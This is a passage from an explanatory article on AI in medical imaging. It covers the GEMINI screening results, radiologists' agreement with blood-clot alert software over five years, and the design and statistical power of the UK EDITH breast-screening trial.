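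With so few women, the true rate could still be up to about 3 cancers per 10,000, even though none were found. The simulation also assumes that the first reader would be just as careful without a colleague reading the same images. Even so, it suggests that a second human reader adds very little when a first reader and an AI set to high sensitivity have both cleared a woman.

GEMINI also shows how often an AI reader can be unavailable in practice. A coding error in an old computer system kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software, and the AI couldn't read another 1,260 because of its exclusion criteria. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the AI beforehand, but the team lacked the time and the approvals. The AI then flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The service also postponed changes to its X-ray machines during the study,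 but it couldn't postpone them indefinitely.

### Several years of AI use in a hospital system

Trials last a year or two, so they reveal little about how readers behave once they are used to an AI. The hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed had used its blood-clot software for up to five years. The software reads the CT scans of patients with a suspected clot in the lungs and shows an alert if it finds a clot. Radiologists nearly always have the scan open when the alert arrives, so the alert is advice during their read rather than a separate second opinion.

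Across 62,915 scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 96.7%. Both found a clot in 8.9% and neither did in 87.8%. Only the AI found one in 1.7%, and only the radiologist did in 1.6%. If the radiologist was always right, radiologists found about 1,000 clots the AI missed and corrected about 1,070 false alarms. But no one independently checked the final diagnoses, so these figures only count disagreements, and the true human contribution could be much smaller.

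Repeat scans within 30 days give some indication of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When only the radiologist had found a clot, both called 54% of repeat scans clear. Treatment can dissolve a clot, so a clear repeat scan doesn't necessarily mean the first finding was a false alarm. Even when both had found a clot at first, both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans.

When only the AI had found a clot on the first scan, both the AI and the radiologist found one on 31% of the repeat scans. Some of these were probably clots the radiologist had wrongly dismissed, though others may have been new. The percentages imply only about 26 repeat scans in this group. Doctors also tend to rescan patients who are still unwell, so the share among all dismissed flags is probably lower.

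The decline in overruling described earlier, from 30% of AI-flagged clots to 12%, is an average across radiologists who varied widely. By year five, the median radiologist rejected none of the AI's flags, while those who disagreed most rejected about half. A radiologist who accepts every flag can still find clots that the AI missed but can't remove any of its false alarms.

Part of this spread is chance. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month, which would include about seven AI-flagged clots a year. A radiologist who rejected 12% of flags on average would have about a 40% chance of rejecting none of the seven. But radiologists also varied in how closely they attended to the alerts. Those who looked at the AI's key image for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of its positive findings, while those who looked much less often and those who looked much more often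 both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who looked less often were ignoring the software and those who looked more often were checking it closely. The two groups can't be told apart by their agreement rate, although only close checking would be likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

### What the EDITH trial can settle

The largest test so far, EDITH, is under way in the UK but has no results yet. Recruitment has started at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 sites, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a target of 660,000 women, with enrolment planned to end in November 2028.

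The trial randomises whole clinic days, so all the women screened at a centre on one day have the same arrangement:

- In the control group, two people read each woman's images as usual.
- In the second group, one person reads first and the AI replaces the second reader.
- In the third group, the AI reads first. One person reads the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, all knowing the AI's opinion. Images with a very high score always go to arbitration.

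The researchers randomly assign each centre one AI product, which it uses in all three arrangements. The trial team has tested four products for accuracy, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. Before joining fully, each centre has a short period when two people read as usual and can also consult the AI. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says this lets readers become familiar with the software. This period addresses one weakness of the arbitration experiments, but readers' habits could keep changing for years, as they did with the blood-clot software.

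EDITH should measure the effect of replacement precisely. With about 220,000 women in each group and the usual English detection rate of nearly 9 per 1,000, it could estimate a difference in detection to within roughly 0.6 per 1,000. This margin ignores clustering by clinic day, which would widen it a little. The team considers one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women worthwhile and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000.

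As worded in the registry, the test is whether the difference in detection is at least one per 1,000, which is a stricter standard than a difference above zero. If AI really found exactly one more cancer per 1,000, the trial would usually fail that test while showing clearly that AI had found more. The eventual analysis may instead treat the figure as a target for planning the sample size.

The first main results will also come before the data on interval cancers. They won't establish whether AI prevents late diagnoses, because a group could have more cancers found at screening and still have just as many surface later, as MASAI's figures illustrate. The final analysis will come after women have had another screen or more than three years of follow-up.

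In every group of the EDITH trial, at least one person looks at each image, and at least two people make the final decisions about cancer detection. Because the AI never decides alone, comparing the groups can't show what the remaining human reader adds, however many women take part.

Researchers could still answer that question with the trial's data. In the second group, the first person reads before the AI gives its opinion, so the two opinions should be independent. That group alone should include about 1,900 cancers found at screening, more than twice the 860 or so needed, by the earlier calculation, for a reasonable estimate of shared misses. The researchers also plan to run the competing AI products on stored mammograms from the study near the end of the trial. If they publish the AI's and the first reader's opinions for each woman, along with the arbiters' decisions and the cancers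 that appear later, others will be able to compare the AI alone with the AI plus a person in the same women.
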